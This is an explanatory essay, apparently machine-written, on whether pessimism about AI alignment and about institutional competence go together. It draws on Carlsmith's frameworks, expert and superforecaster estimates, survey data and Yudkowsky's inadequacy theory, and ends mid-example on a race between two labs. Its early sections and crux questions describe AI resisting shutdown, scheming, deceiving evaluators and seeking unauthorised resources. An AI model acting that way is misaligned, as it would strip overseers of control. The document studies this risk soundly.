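# Why pessimism about AI alignment goes with pessimism about institutions

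## Two questions: how hard alignment is, and how well institutions would respond

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. The task exists because engineers train large neural networks on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour as rules, so the networks develop tendencies that nobody specifically chose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two ways this training can go wrong. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more correct. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent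 to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An agent that misses a coin harms nobody, but a far more capable system with the same sort of fault might. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, lists the behaviours to fear from an AI, which are resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or motives, ignoring instructions and seeking unauthorised resources. In the worst case, which he calls loss of control, AIs do this on such a scale, and people fail so badly at correcting it, that AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up powerless or dead. Catastrophic AI risk is a wider term that also covers deliberate misuse. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one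 that causes deaths, injuries or destruction comparable to a major natural disaster, and one of its examples is a malicious user who learns from an AI how to build weapons of mass destruction. People who worry about alignment mostly have loss of control in mind, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises much of the literature for never defining the control that people would lose.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. According to Bengio and colleagues, some think human extinction is plausible. Others think catastrophe is implausible, either because AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. The second reason is partly a claim about machines, but it also assumes that someone will do the monitoring, believe the alarm and switch the system off.

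Technical pessimism is the belief that aligning very capable AI is a hard scientific and engineering problem. Institutional competence is how well AI laboratories, governments and international bodies would notice AI danger, coordinate on it and respond to it, and institutional pessimism is the belief that this competence is too low for the problem. People who hold one belief tend to hold the other. This is a little odd, because a bridge can be hard to build in a county with an excellent highways department, and it isn't obvious why opinions about AI should work differently.

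Few people hold either belief outright, so it helps to speak of credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term for a limited disaster, a Chernobyl for AI, but looser usage includes near misses that hurt nobody. Legislators have faced the same choice. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which also covers some events that only raise the risk, such as deceptive evasion by an AI. A person's count of past warning shots will depend a good deal on which usage they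 have in mind.

### Carlsmith's two profiles

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025) splits the alignment challenge into two parts. One is the problem profile, the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard. These include which training methods produce AIs that scheme (that is, feign cooperation while pursuing other aims), which errors in training lead to which kinds of misalignment, and how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI's reasoning in a form that humans can read. Nobody knows all of these facts yet, and nobody can choose them, because developers control which training method they use but not what it produces.

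The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure. Failure here means loss of control, and Carlsmith counts two ways of avoiding it. In victory, people keep control and gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. In costly non-failure, they keep control but give up some of those benefits. A more competent civilization avoids failure on harder problems.

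He divides competence into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, for instance through better methods of shaping an AI's motives or tighter limits on what a badly motivated AI could do. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, including through tests for dangerous capabilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development when safety requires it, and it ranges from one company's caution to government enforcement.

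A single developer has to keep the most capable AI system it has built below the most capable one it could build safely. Safety progress raises this safe limit, risk evaluation measures both the limit and how capable the developer's systems already are, and restraint keeps the developer from exceeding the limit. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers need a heat-lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the self-control to wait until they have melted it. Even very good safety techniques are not much use without risk evaluation, because the developer can't tell where to apply them.

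He adds a catch-all fourth factor, backdrop capacity, for the general health of a society, including its wealth and education, the quality of its public debate, the trustworthiness of its government and courts, and its ability to settle conflicts. These conditions contribute to the other three factors. The situation is worse with many developers, because one careful company does not make the others careful, and each may take bigger risks for fear that a rival will get ahead.

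Carlsmith's scheme does not separate the two questions cleanly. He counts safety progress as part of competence, although it consists largely of scientists working on the technical problem. A forecast such as "researchers will not solve alignment in time" therefore combines a view of how hard the problem is with a view of the researchers, their funding and their deadline. Institutional competence in the ordinary sense is narrower than Carlsmith's competence and consists mostly of risk evaluation and restraint. He also concedes that a single scale of hardness is a simplification, since interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) might help with one problem profile and not another. Two people who agree that alignment is hard may be thinking of quite different obstacles.

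Bengio and colleagues make a similar division. They argue that loss of control requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Propensity depends on alignment, while the deployment environment depends on people's decisions, such as whether to let an AI execute code, move money or work inside an energy grid. Bengio and colleagues expect economic incentives and strategic pressure to shape those decisions.

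### Combining the two

Carlsmith's rule takes each possible problem profile, multiplies its probability by the probability of how civilization would fare on it, and adds up the results. With a single scale of difficulty *d*, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ P(*d*) × P(failure | *d*)

The sign Σ means "add up over all levels of difficulty", and P(failure | *d*) is the probability of failure if the difficulty is *d*.

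A forecaster might recognise only two levels of alignment difficulty, easy and hard, and give each a credence of 0.5. She thinks civilization would fail 5% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Her total probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325. She then decides that governments would respond much better than she had assumed, and cuts the failure rate for the hard level to 30%. Her total drops to 0.175, although her view of how hard alignment is has not changed.

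Someone who is optimistic about the technical problem but has a low opinion of institutions can still arrive at a substantial probability of catastrophe. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that alignment is hard, and that institutions would fail 95% of the time if it is and 25% of the time if it isn't, his total is (0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.32. People often state their worry about AI as a single probability of catastrophe, and others can't tell from it whether the worry comes from pessimism about alignment or about institutions.

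With two levels of competence as well, there are four possible futures.

| | Institutions respond competently | Institutions respond badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Ordinary engineering and regulation suffice, and people gain the benefits of very capable AI without losing control of it. | Companies cut corners and governments react late, but most systems prove manageable, and the harm comes mainly from accidents and misuse. |
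| **Alignment is hard** | People see the danger in time, slow down, and accept costly non-failure unless and until research catches up. | Developers race past the level they can handle safely, and loss of control is the likely result. |

Competence matters in both rows, but far more in the bottom one.

### Which institutions

"Institutions" covers bodies that a person may rate very differently. Laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced systems, can restrain themselves without anyone's permission. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), describes a leading company "burning a lead", or slowing down while it is ahead and using the time for safety. The company has only as much time as its lead, which may be very little in a close race. A company can also drop out of the race, but the companies that stay in keep creating the risk.

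A government can impose rules on every company in its territory at once. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to demand safety cases from AI developers at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and he thinks regulation with real force is fairly likely to arrive as AI transforms more of life. He calls himself comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". Thin evidence makes it hard to judge how well a government is responding. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A slow government can therefore look prudent or incompetent, depending on what the observer already believes about the danger.

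Carlsmith considers international agreements the harder case, because no world government exists to enforce them and he isn't sure one would be desirable. Partial tools do exist, including treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspection bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. Researchers in companies, universities and state institutes also contribute by doing the safety work and designing many of the tests.

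Someone can admire scientists, partly trust regulators and have no faith in international agreements. But distrust of international agreements may be enough by itself to make a person pessimistic about institutions, because strict laws in one country achieve only so much if developers in another carry on.

### Three kinds of independence

People who call the difficulty of alignment and the competence of institutions "independent" may mean any of three things, and whether it is reasonable to be pessimistic about both depends heavily on which one they mean.

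Logical independence means that neither claim entails the other. This plainly holds, since none of the four futures in the table contains a contradiction.

Causal independence means that neither thing influences the other. No parliament can change what a training method produces, so competence does not affect the problem profile, but the problem profile could well affect competence. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. If you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so you may well prefer to hold back as well. That reason for restraint exists only because alignment is hard in the example; without the extinction risk, the country that rushes simply wins.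 Hard alignment could therefore improve the response if leaders recognise the difficulty. It could also worsen the response, since expensive safety measures tempt competitors to skip them.

Probabilistic independence is relative to the evidence a person has. Given evidence E, the two are independent for her if

P(hard and weak | E) = P(hard | E) × P(weak | E)

where "weak" stands for institutions that would respond badly. In practice this means that if she learned for certain that alignment was hard, she would have no reason to change her mind about institutions.

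Two claims can be probabilistically dependent even if neither implies or causes the other. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how fast AI will improve and thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, she gives a credence of 0.8 to hard alignment and 0.8 to weak institutions, because scientists and legislators would both run short of time. If progress is slow, she gives 0.2 to each. Within each case, she treats the two claims as independent. Her overall credence in each claim is then 0.5, but her credence in both together is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, whereas overall independence would give 0.25. If she learns that alignment is hard, she should raise her credence in weak institutions from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68.

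The dependence also raises her overall estimate of the chance of failure. Suppose that chance is 0.9 with hard alignment and weak institutions, 0.3 with hard alignment and competent institutions, 0.08 with easy alignment and weak institutions, and 0.02 with easy alignment and competent institutions. If the two questions are independent, her estimate is 0.325, as before. If they are correlated as described, it is about 0.37. The estimate rises because weak institutions add the most risk when alignment is hard, and the correlation makes that combination more likely.

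Evidence can also make pessimism about one question a reason for less pessimism about the other. If an AI deceives its users after release, either hard alignment or a careless company could explain it, so the news should raise our credence in both. If an inquiry then finds that the company was careless, the case for hard alignment weakens again, because carelessness already accounts for the deception. Statisticians call this explaining away: two independent causes become dependent in our beliefs once we observe something that either could explain.

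This concerns one person's credences, whereas the association between the two pessimisms is a pattern across many people. Even if everyone in a group treated the questions as unrelated, their answers might still correlate, for example because some of them had read gloomier material on both subjects. Showing that alignment and institutions are separate topics doesn't show that someone who is pessimistic about both has made a mistake. To show that, one would have to look at the evidence the person had.

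## What surveys and forecasts show about the two beliefs

To measure how strongly the two pessimisms go together, a survey would ideally ask the same people separate questions about alignment and about institutions. The closest evidence comes from reviews of Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked, asked outside reviewers for comments, and most of them gave their own probabilities for each step of his argument.

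### Ten reviewers of Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power works in the real world, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. It has six premises, and Carlsmith gives each a percentage probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. Timelines: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
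2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-Impact Failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
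5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. The Alignment Difficulty premise is close to what technical pessimists believe. No premise is purely about institutions, but the fourth and fifth partly depend on them. Whether a flawed system does a trillion dollars of damage depends on how carefully companies test it and how fast anyone reacts to smaller accidents. Whether that damage then leads to permanent disempowerment depends on what governments and everyone else do next.

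Ten reviewers gave numbers for all three of the middle premises. Two others did not, because Nate Soares answered differently worded versions and an anonymous computer scientist gave no figure for Alignment Difficulty. Soares expects civilization to respond so incompetently that things could go wrong even if alignment is not very hard.

| Reviewer | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
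|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

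The reviewers did not report correlations, but the table has enough data to calculate them. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment is about 0.81. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the reviewers' estimates, is about 0.83. Some of the correlation comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher who put both premises near zero, but the Pearson correlation is still about 0.68 without him.

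High-Impact Failures, by contrast, has a rank correlation with Alignment Difficulty of only about 0.10. Most of the gap between the two results comes from Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, who gave the highest figure in the table for Alignment Difficulty and the lowest for High-Impact Failures. This reviewer expected warning shots and feedback to prevent failures on that scale, but thought that if one happened anyway, disempowerment would very probably follow. Without Anonymous 1, the rank correlation rises to about 0.51.

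It isn't obvious which of the two premises better measures institutional pessimism, since a competent society could step in at either stage. Multiplying them avoids the choice. The product is the reviewer's probability that, if alignment is hard, the result is permanent disempowerment, which roughly corresponds to Carlsmith's later question of how civilization would fare at a given level of difficulty. The rank correlation between this product and Alignment Difficulty is about 0.41, or about 0.80 without Anonymous 1. The table suggests an association, but whether it looks moderate or strong depends on a single reviewer.

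Ten reviewers is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from experts, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.81 would run from about 0.36 to 0.95, and without Thorstad the interval around the 0.68 would start barely above zero. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, several reviewers already worked on AI risk, and people who agree to review a long report on the subject are unusual.

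The premises are also conditional, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. Ben Garfinkel gave Alignment Difficulty 15%, but to estimate Disempowerment he had to suppose that alignment was difficult and that AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. If he did this perfectly, his low figure of 30% for Disempowerment can't simply reflect a belief that alignment is easy. But people find this sort of supposing difficult. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Soares both raised the "multi-stage fallacy", the worry that splitting an argument into many steps produces totals that are too low, partly because forecasters don't fully suppose the earlier steps to be true. If that happened here, optimism about Alignment Difficulty probably lowered some estimates for Disempowerment, and part of the correlation is an artefact of the format.

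A third weakness is that Disempowerment combines the power of AI systems with society's ability to correct them. Among the reviewers, Kokotajlo doubted that civilization would respond adequately, and said that a lot of optimism comes down to, or correlates with, expecting warning shots. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved itself very suddenly or kept up a coordinated deception for a long time, and he mentioned cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AIs. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, which isn't mainly a matter of institutions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought Carlsmith should have made warning shots a separate variable. That would have made the reviews more informative about institutional pessimism.

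David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, is a useful exception at the other end. He gave Alignment Difficulty only 30%, because he suspects that learning to build such systems and learning to understand their goals are closely connected. But he put High-Impact Failures at 95% and Disempowerment at 75%. He and Anonymous 1 hold almost opposite views of the technical problem, yet they reached the same overall risk of 2%. (Wallace's total is low mainly because he thinks there is only a 10% chance of such systems by 2070.)

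### Superforecasters who thought alignment was hard and failure unlikely

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one of them first reviewed the report separately, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added their judgments. The final figures, from May 2023, are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

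| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic on the technical question than Carlsmith and five of the ten reviewers above. But their estimate for Disempowerment was one eighth of his, and lower than every reviewer's except Thorstad's. Together, Carlsmith's estimates for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment imply about a 26% chance that hard alignment would lead to disempowerment, while the superforecasters' medians imply about 1.25%.

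This is the clearest case of a group that expects alignment to be hard but still expects people to avoid the worst outcomes. It contradicts the simplest explanation of the association, that anyone who comes to think alignment is hard will become pessimistic about everything that follows.

But a group median doesn't show how individuals differ. The superforecasters who found alignment hardest may also have been the most worried about disempowerment, as was true of the ten reviewers, even though the group as a whole was relaxed about it. The medians also don't show how much of the 5% reflects faith in governments rather than a belief that AI systems won't be powerful enough to defeat everybody. And the low totals depend on the question. The same project asked for the chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as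 people across the board), supposing that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters gave 6%, although this question covers a much longer period and assumes that the technology exists.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to their forecasts on long-range questions, where nobody has much of a track record. But he conceded that he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him, so their disagreement should carry some weight.

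### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, shows some of the reasoning behind such numbers. It describes an adversarial collaboration in which superforecasters and people who fear AI worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. In the institute's tournament on existential risks a year earlier, the median AI expert had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of debate had barely changed either group's forecasts.

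This time the organisers picked eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all with tournament forecasts below 1%. They also picked eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. They began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum, wrote forecasts with reasons, and had a video call every fortnight with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

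The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could describe the other's arguments fairly, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap.

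The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, only shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

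For the concerned group, four of the five most informative questions were about alignment or tests for dangerous AI behaviour, such as whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. The fifth was whether there would be a war between major powers. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if there was and about 19% if there wasn't. The sceptics' estimates depended more on whether other superforecasters would become worried, whether anyone would develop technology able to kill everyone, and whether AIs would be caught seeking power.

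The Forecasting Research Institute's summary lists four main drivers of disagreement: how adequately society will respond, how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how commonly AI will develop goals that lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. On society's response, the sceptics said that governments usually regulate effectively and that people react to a threat, in one participant's words, like an immune system. Their opponents pointed to nuclear weapons, climate change, and commercial pressure against caution.

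The two pessimisms appear together in the participants' own words. At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, wrote that "alignment looks really hard, civilizational coordination also looks hard". The sceptics' list included the claim that humans will probably solve alignment and an expectation of good guardrails.

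The match is not perfect, though. A sceptic called Blake told a concerned participant that current safeguards didn't seem sufficient and that he didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. He guessed the result would be "haphazard and partially effective". That is a fairly gloomy view of both questions, yet Blake put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for many possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. His opponent wondered why nearly all of those possibilities would turn out well.

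The participants' forecasts of what governments would do fit the expected pattern even less well.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| US rules require testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| An intergovernmental body including the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 25% | 15% |
| Enforced international agreements stop AI research for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
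| AI regulation (a question on which forecasters spent about an hour) | 36% | 50% |
| Theorists find a solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accept | 5% | 5% |

If institutional pessimism meant expecting governments to do nothing, the concerned group would not qualify. Its median member thought a testing requirement eight times as likely as the median sceptic did. But the median concerned estimate of catastrophe was the same, 21%, whether or not the requirement came in. These participants expected officials to act and did not expect this particular action to help, which is a different kind of pessimism from expecting paralysis. (Rosenberg and colleagues do warn that awkward wording may explain some of the questions that moved nobody.)

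The sceptics' 10% is also hard to interpret. It could reflect doubt about governments, but they argued the opposite in discussion. They probably doubted that AI would look dangerous enough by 2030 to provoke such a rule. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. A forecast of regulation therefore reflects expectations about both officials and the events they will face. Forecasters also spent ten minutes or less on most of these questions. On the one regulation question they spent about an hour on, the sceptics were more optimistic than the concerned group.

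In the last row, both groups gave a 5% chance to a theoretical solution by 2030. On hearing of one, the concerned group would have cut its estimate of catastrophe from about 24% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. People can apparently agree on how soon researchers will solve the problem but disagree about whether a solution is needed.

Participants' reactions to events outside the study revealed more about their views of institutions than the cruxes did. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out, and politicians had started talking about AI risk. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the policy response as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more achievable. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had been thinking harder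 about regulation and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". That participant's earlier estimate, at least, had not rested on a considered view of governments, so a high estimate of AI risk is not, by itself, evidence that someone has thought about institutions and judged them inadequate. In the closing survey, no concerned participant named policy as the main point of disagreement with the sceptics, although some sceptics mentioned society's reaction.

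The organisers also chose the two groups for their opposite estimates of risk. Anything that influences those estimates will tend to differ between the groups, so comparing them can't show how strong the association is among AI experts in general.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys avoid or at least reduce that problem, but they have mostly asked about only one of the two beliefs at a time. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report the fullest data on trust in institutions. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17% of those they contacted. Each respondent rated how far they would trust each of five organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

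Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while the American public gave the UN 1.06 in a similar survey the year before. Researchers had much less trust in national governments and militaries. Those working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 the public gave it. They trusted Facebook least among American technology companies, and had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

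These researchers trusted international bodies more than national ones, whereas Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements. But the questions differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an organisation would act in the public interest if it had the power to shape AI, while Carlsmith asks whether countries could reach and enforce an agreement. Someone could therefore trust the UN's intentions and still doubt that it can do much.

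In the same survey, 68% of respondents wanted researchers to give AI safety, broadly defined, a higher priority. Zhang and colleagues report this separately from the results on trust, and two averages can't show whether the people who worried about safety were also the ones who distrusted governments. Wanting more safety research is also a weak sign of technical pessimism, because someone might think the problem is easy but neglected. The answers predate ChatGPT by three years, and the companies and the technology have changed a great deal since then.

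A more recent survey covers control of AI but not institutions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two thirds were academics, and most of the few safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

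Field then drew a network of beliefs, linking two of them when the correlation between the answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He found two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated, and that we can always turn AIs off. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, they tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn AIs off (a mean of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). The mean for the same statement was 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics.

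Of the nine statements in Field's survey, "We can always just turn off our AIs" comes closest to the topic of institutional competence, because somebody has to notice the bad behaviour and decide to shut the AI down. A respondent might disagree because an AI would resist or because a company earning money from it would hesitate, and the survey doesn't separate these reasons. Field classes the statement as a technical one. None of the nine statements mentions governments, regulation or cooperation between companies, so the clusters show that beliefs about the nature and danger of AI go together, but not whether beliefs about institutions go with them.

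Field also found that only 15% of respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41% of the rest. Reading about AI safety may make people doubt the off switch, or people who already doubt it may be more likely to read about AI safety. If the same reading also contains gloomy accounts of companies and governments, it could make readers pessimistic about both alignment and institutions. Field's data can't test this. The respondents were also largely self-selected, and only 87 of the 111 reached the last third of the questionnaire.

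None of these surveys or forecasting projects directly asked the same people both how hard alignment is and how well institutions would respond to it. Other surveys from 2025 and 2026 may have done so. A good survey would first ask respondents how hard they think alignment is. It would then have them all assume the same difficulty, for instance that alignment turns out to be hard, and ask what laboratories, national governments and international bodies would each do. It would also need to ask whether those actions would be enough, because the concerned participants in 2023 thought a testing law was likely but did not expect it to make them any safer.

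## The argument that civilization is not adequate to the problem

Someone who expects a testing law to pass and change nothing must think institutions can act and still fail. The best-known argument for this among people who worry about AI is civilizational inadequacy, the claim that society's institutions predictably fail at problems they could in principle solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the first people to write about the danger of misaligned AI, gives the theory behind it in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). The book is mostly about when a person can reasonably believe they know better than an established institution, and its cases come from hospitals, universities, a central bank and the housing market.

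### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

Yudkowsky starts with financial markets. A price is efficient if you can't predict its average movement. If you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is, its price can still be efficient, because the average change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0. Large share markets come close to this because thousands of well-paid people look for wrong prices, and anyone who finds one makes money by correcting it.

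A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mistakes, even obvious ones. In Yudkowsky's imaginary town of Boomville, 20,000 people who believe that house prices only go up compete for 10,000 houses, while shrewd investors expect a crash. If the houses were shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them and buy them back later for less, and their selling would push the price down. Nobody can do that with a house, so the investors can only stay away, and the price remains too high until the crash.

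Adequacy applies the same thinking outside markets. A part of society is adequate at a task, at a given cost, if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do it at that cost. If someone could save 10,000 lives for $100,000 by a well-known method and nobody does, the medical system is inadequate at saving lives at that price.

An inadequate system can be full of clever people working hard. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who will take on any project that brings enough citations and grant-makers who will fund any project that brings enough prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but brings neither will not happen. One altruistic researcher can't get it funded, and one altruistic grant-maker will struggle to find a qualified researcher to do it. Yudkowsky concludes that one well-placed person can often fix a system with a single fault, but a system with two or more can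 stay broken for a long time.

### How sensible people produce a bad result

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups: decision-makers who gain nothing from the right choice, information that cannot reach the people who need it, and bad equilibria that no single actor can leave. His main example is the intravenous feeding of babies who cannot digest food.

From 1961 the fat in the American mixture came from soybean oil, because its designers thought of fat as more or less one substance. Soybean oil supplies too much of one kind of fatty acid and too little of another that the body needs for building tissue. According to figures Yudkowsky takes from a popular book on diet, 30% of babies on soybean oil died by the age of four. Of 42 babies who received fish oil after their livers were already damaged, 4 died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil.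 Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply a better mixture, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines.

The people who could have fixed this had little to gain from it. A doctor who used an unapproved mixture could lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on could be sued. A scientist who ran a large trial to confirm the small ones would get little credit, since fame goes to whoever makes the discovery.

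Information was the next obstacle. Someone who knew how the body processes fats could see that the small studies pointed to a serious problem, but a politician or journalist could not distinguish that person from hundreds of others making alarming claims. Economists compare this to the market for used cars, where the owner of a good car can't prove it's good by saying so, because the owner of a bad one would say the same.

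In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and the journals stay prestigious because they get the best work. These journals prefer new discoveries to repeat studies. An editor who insisted on repeat studies would lose exciting papers to competitors, and a university that ignored prestige would end up with weaker candidates. If everyone switched to a better system at the same time, nobody would want to switch back, but nobody gains by switching first. Yudkowsky considers bad equilibria like this the most important of the three causes.

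### Two laboratories in a race

All three causes have counterparts in AI laboratories. A company that delays a product for safety pays the whole cost of the delay, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit. An engineer who thinks a model is deceiving its testers has to convince managers who also hear from engineers who have noticed nothing, and outsiders have even less evidence.

The comparison is weakest on personal incentives, because the head of an AI laboratory would die in a human extinction, whereas no hospital administrator's life depended on the soybean mixture. Executives who believe in the danger therefore have a strong personal reason to be careful, though each controls only part of the risk.

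The race between laboratories supplies the bad equilibrium. Take two laboratories, A and B, which must each decide whether to pause or continue. Each values finishing first at 100, finishing second at 20, sharing the lead at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 30% if one continues and 50% if both do. (These numbers are invented.)

If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. If only A continues, A can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 and B can expect 0.7 × 20 = 14. If both continue, each is equally likely to finish first or second, which is worth 60 on average, so each can expect 0.5 × 60 = 30.

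| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 14, B gets 70 |
| **A continues** | A gets 70, B gets 14 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

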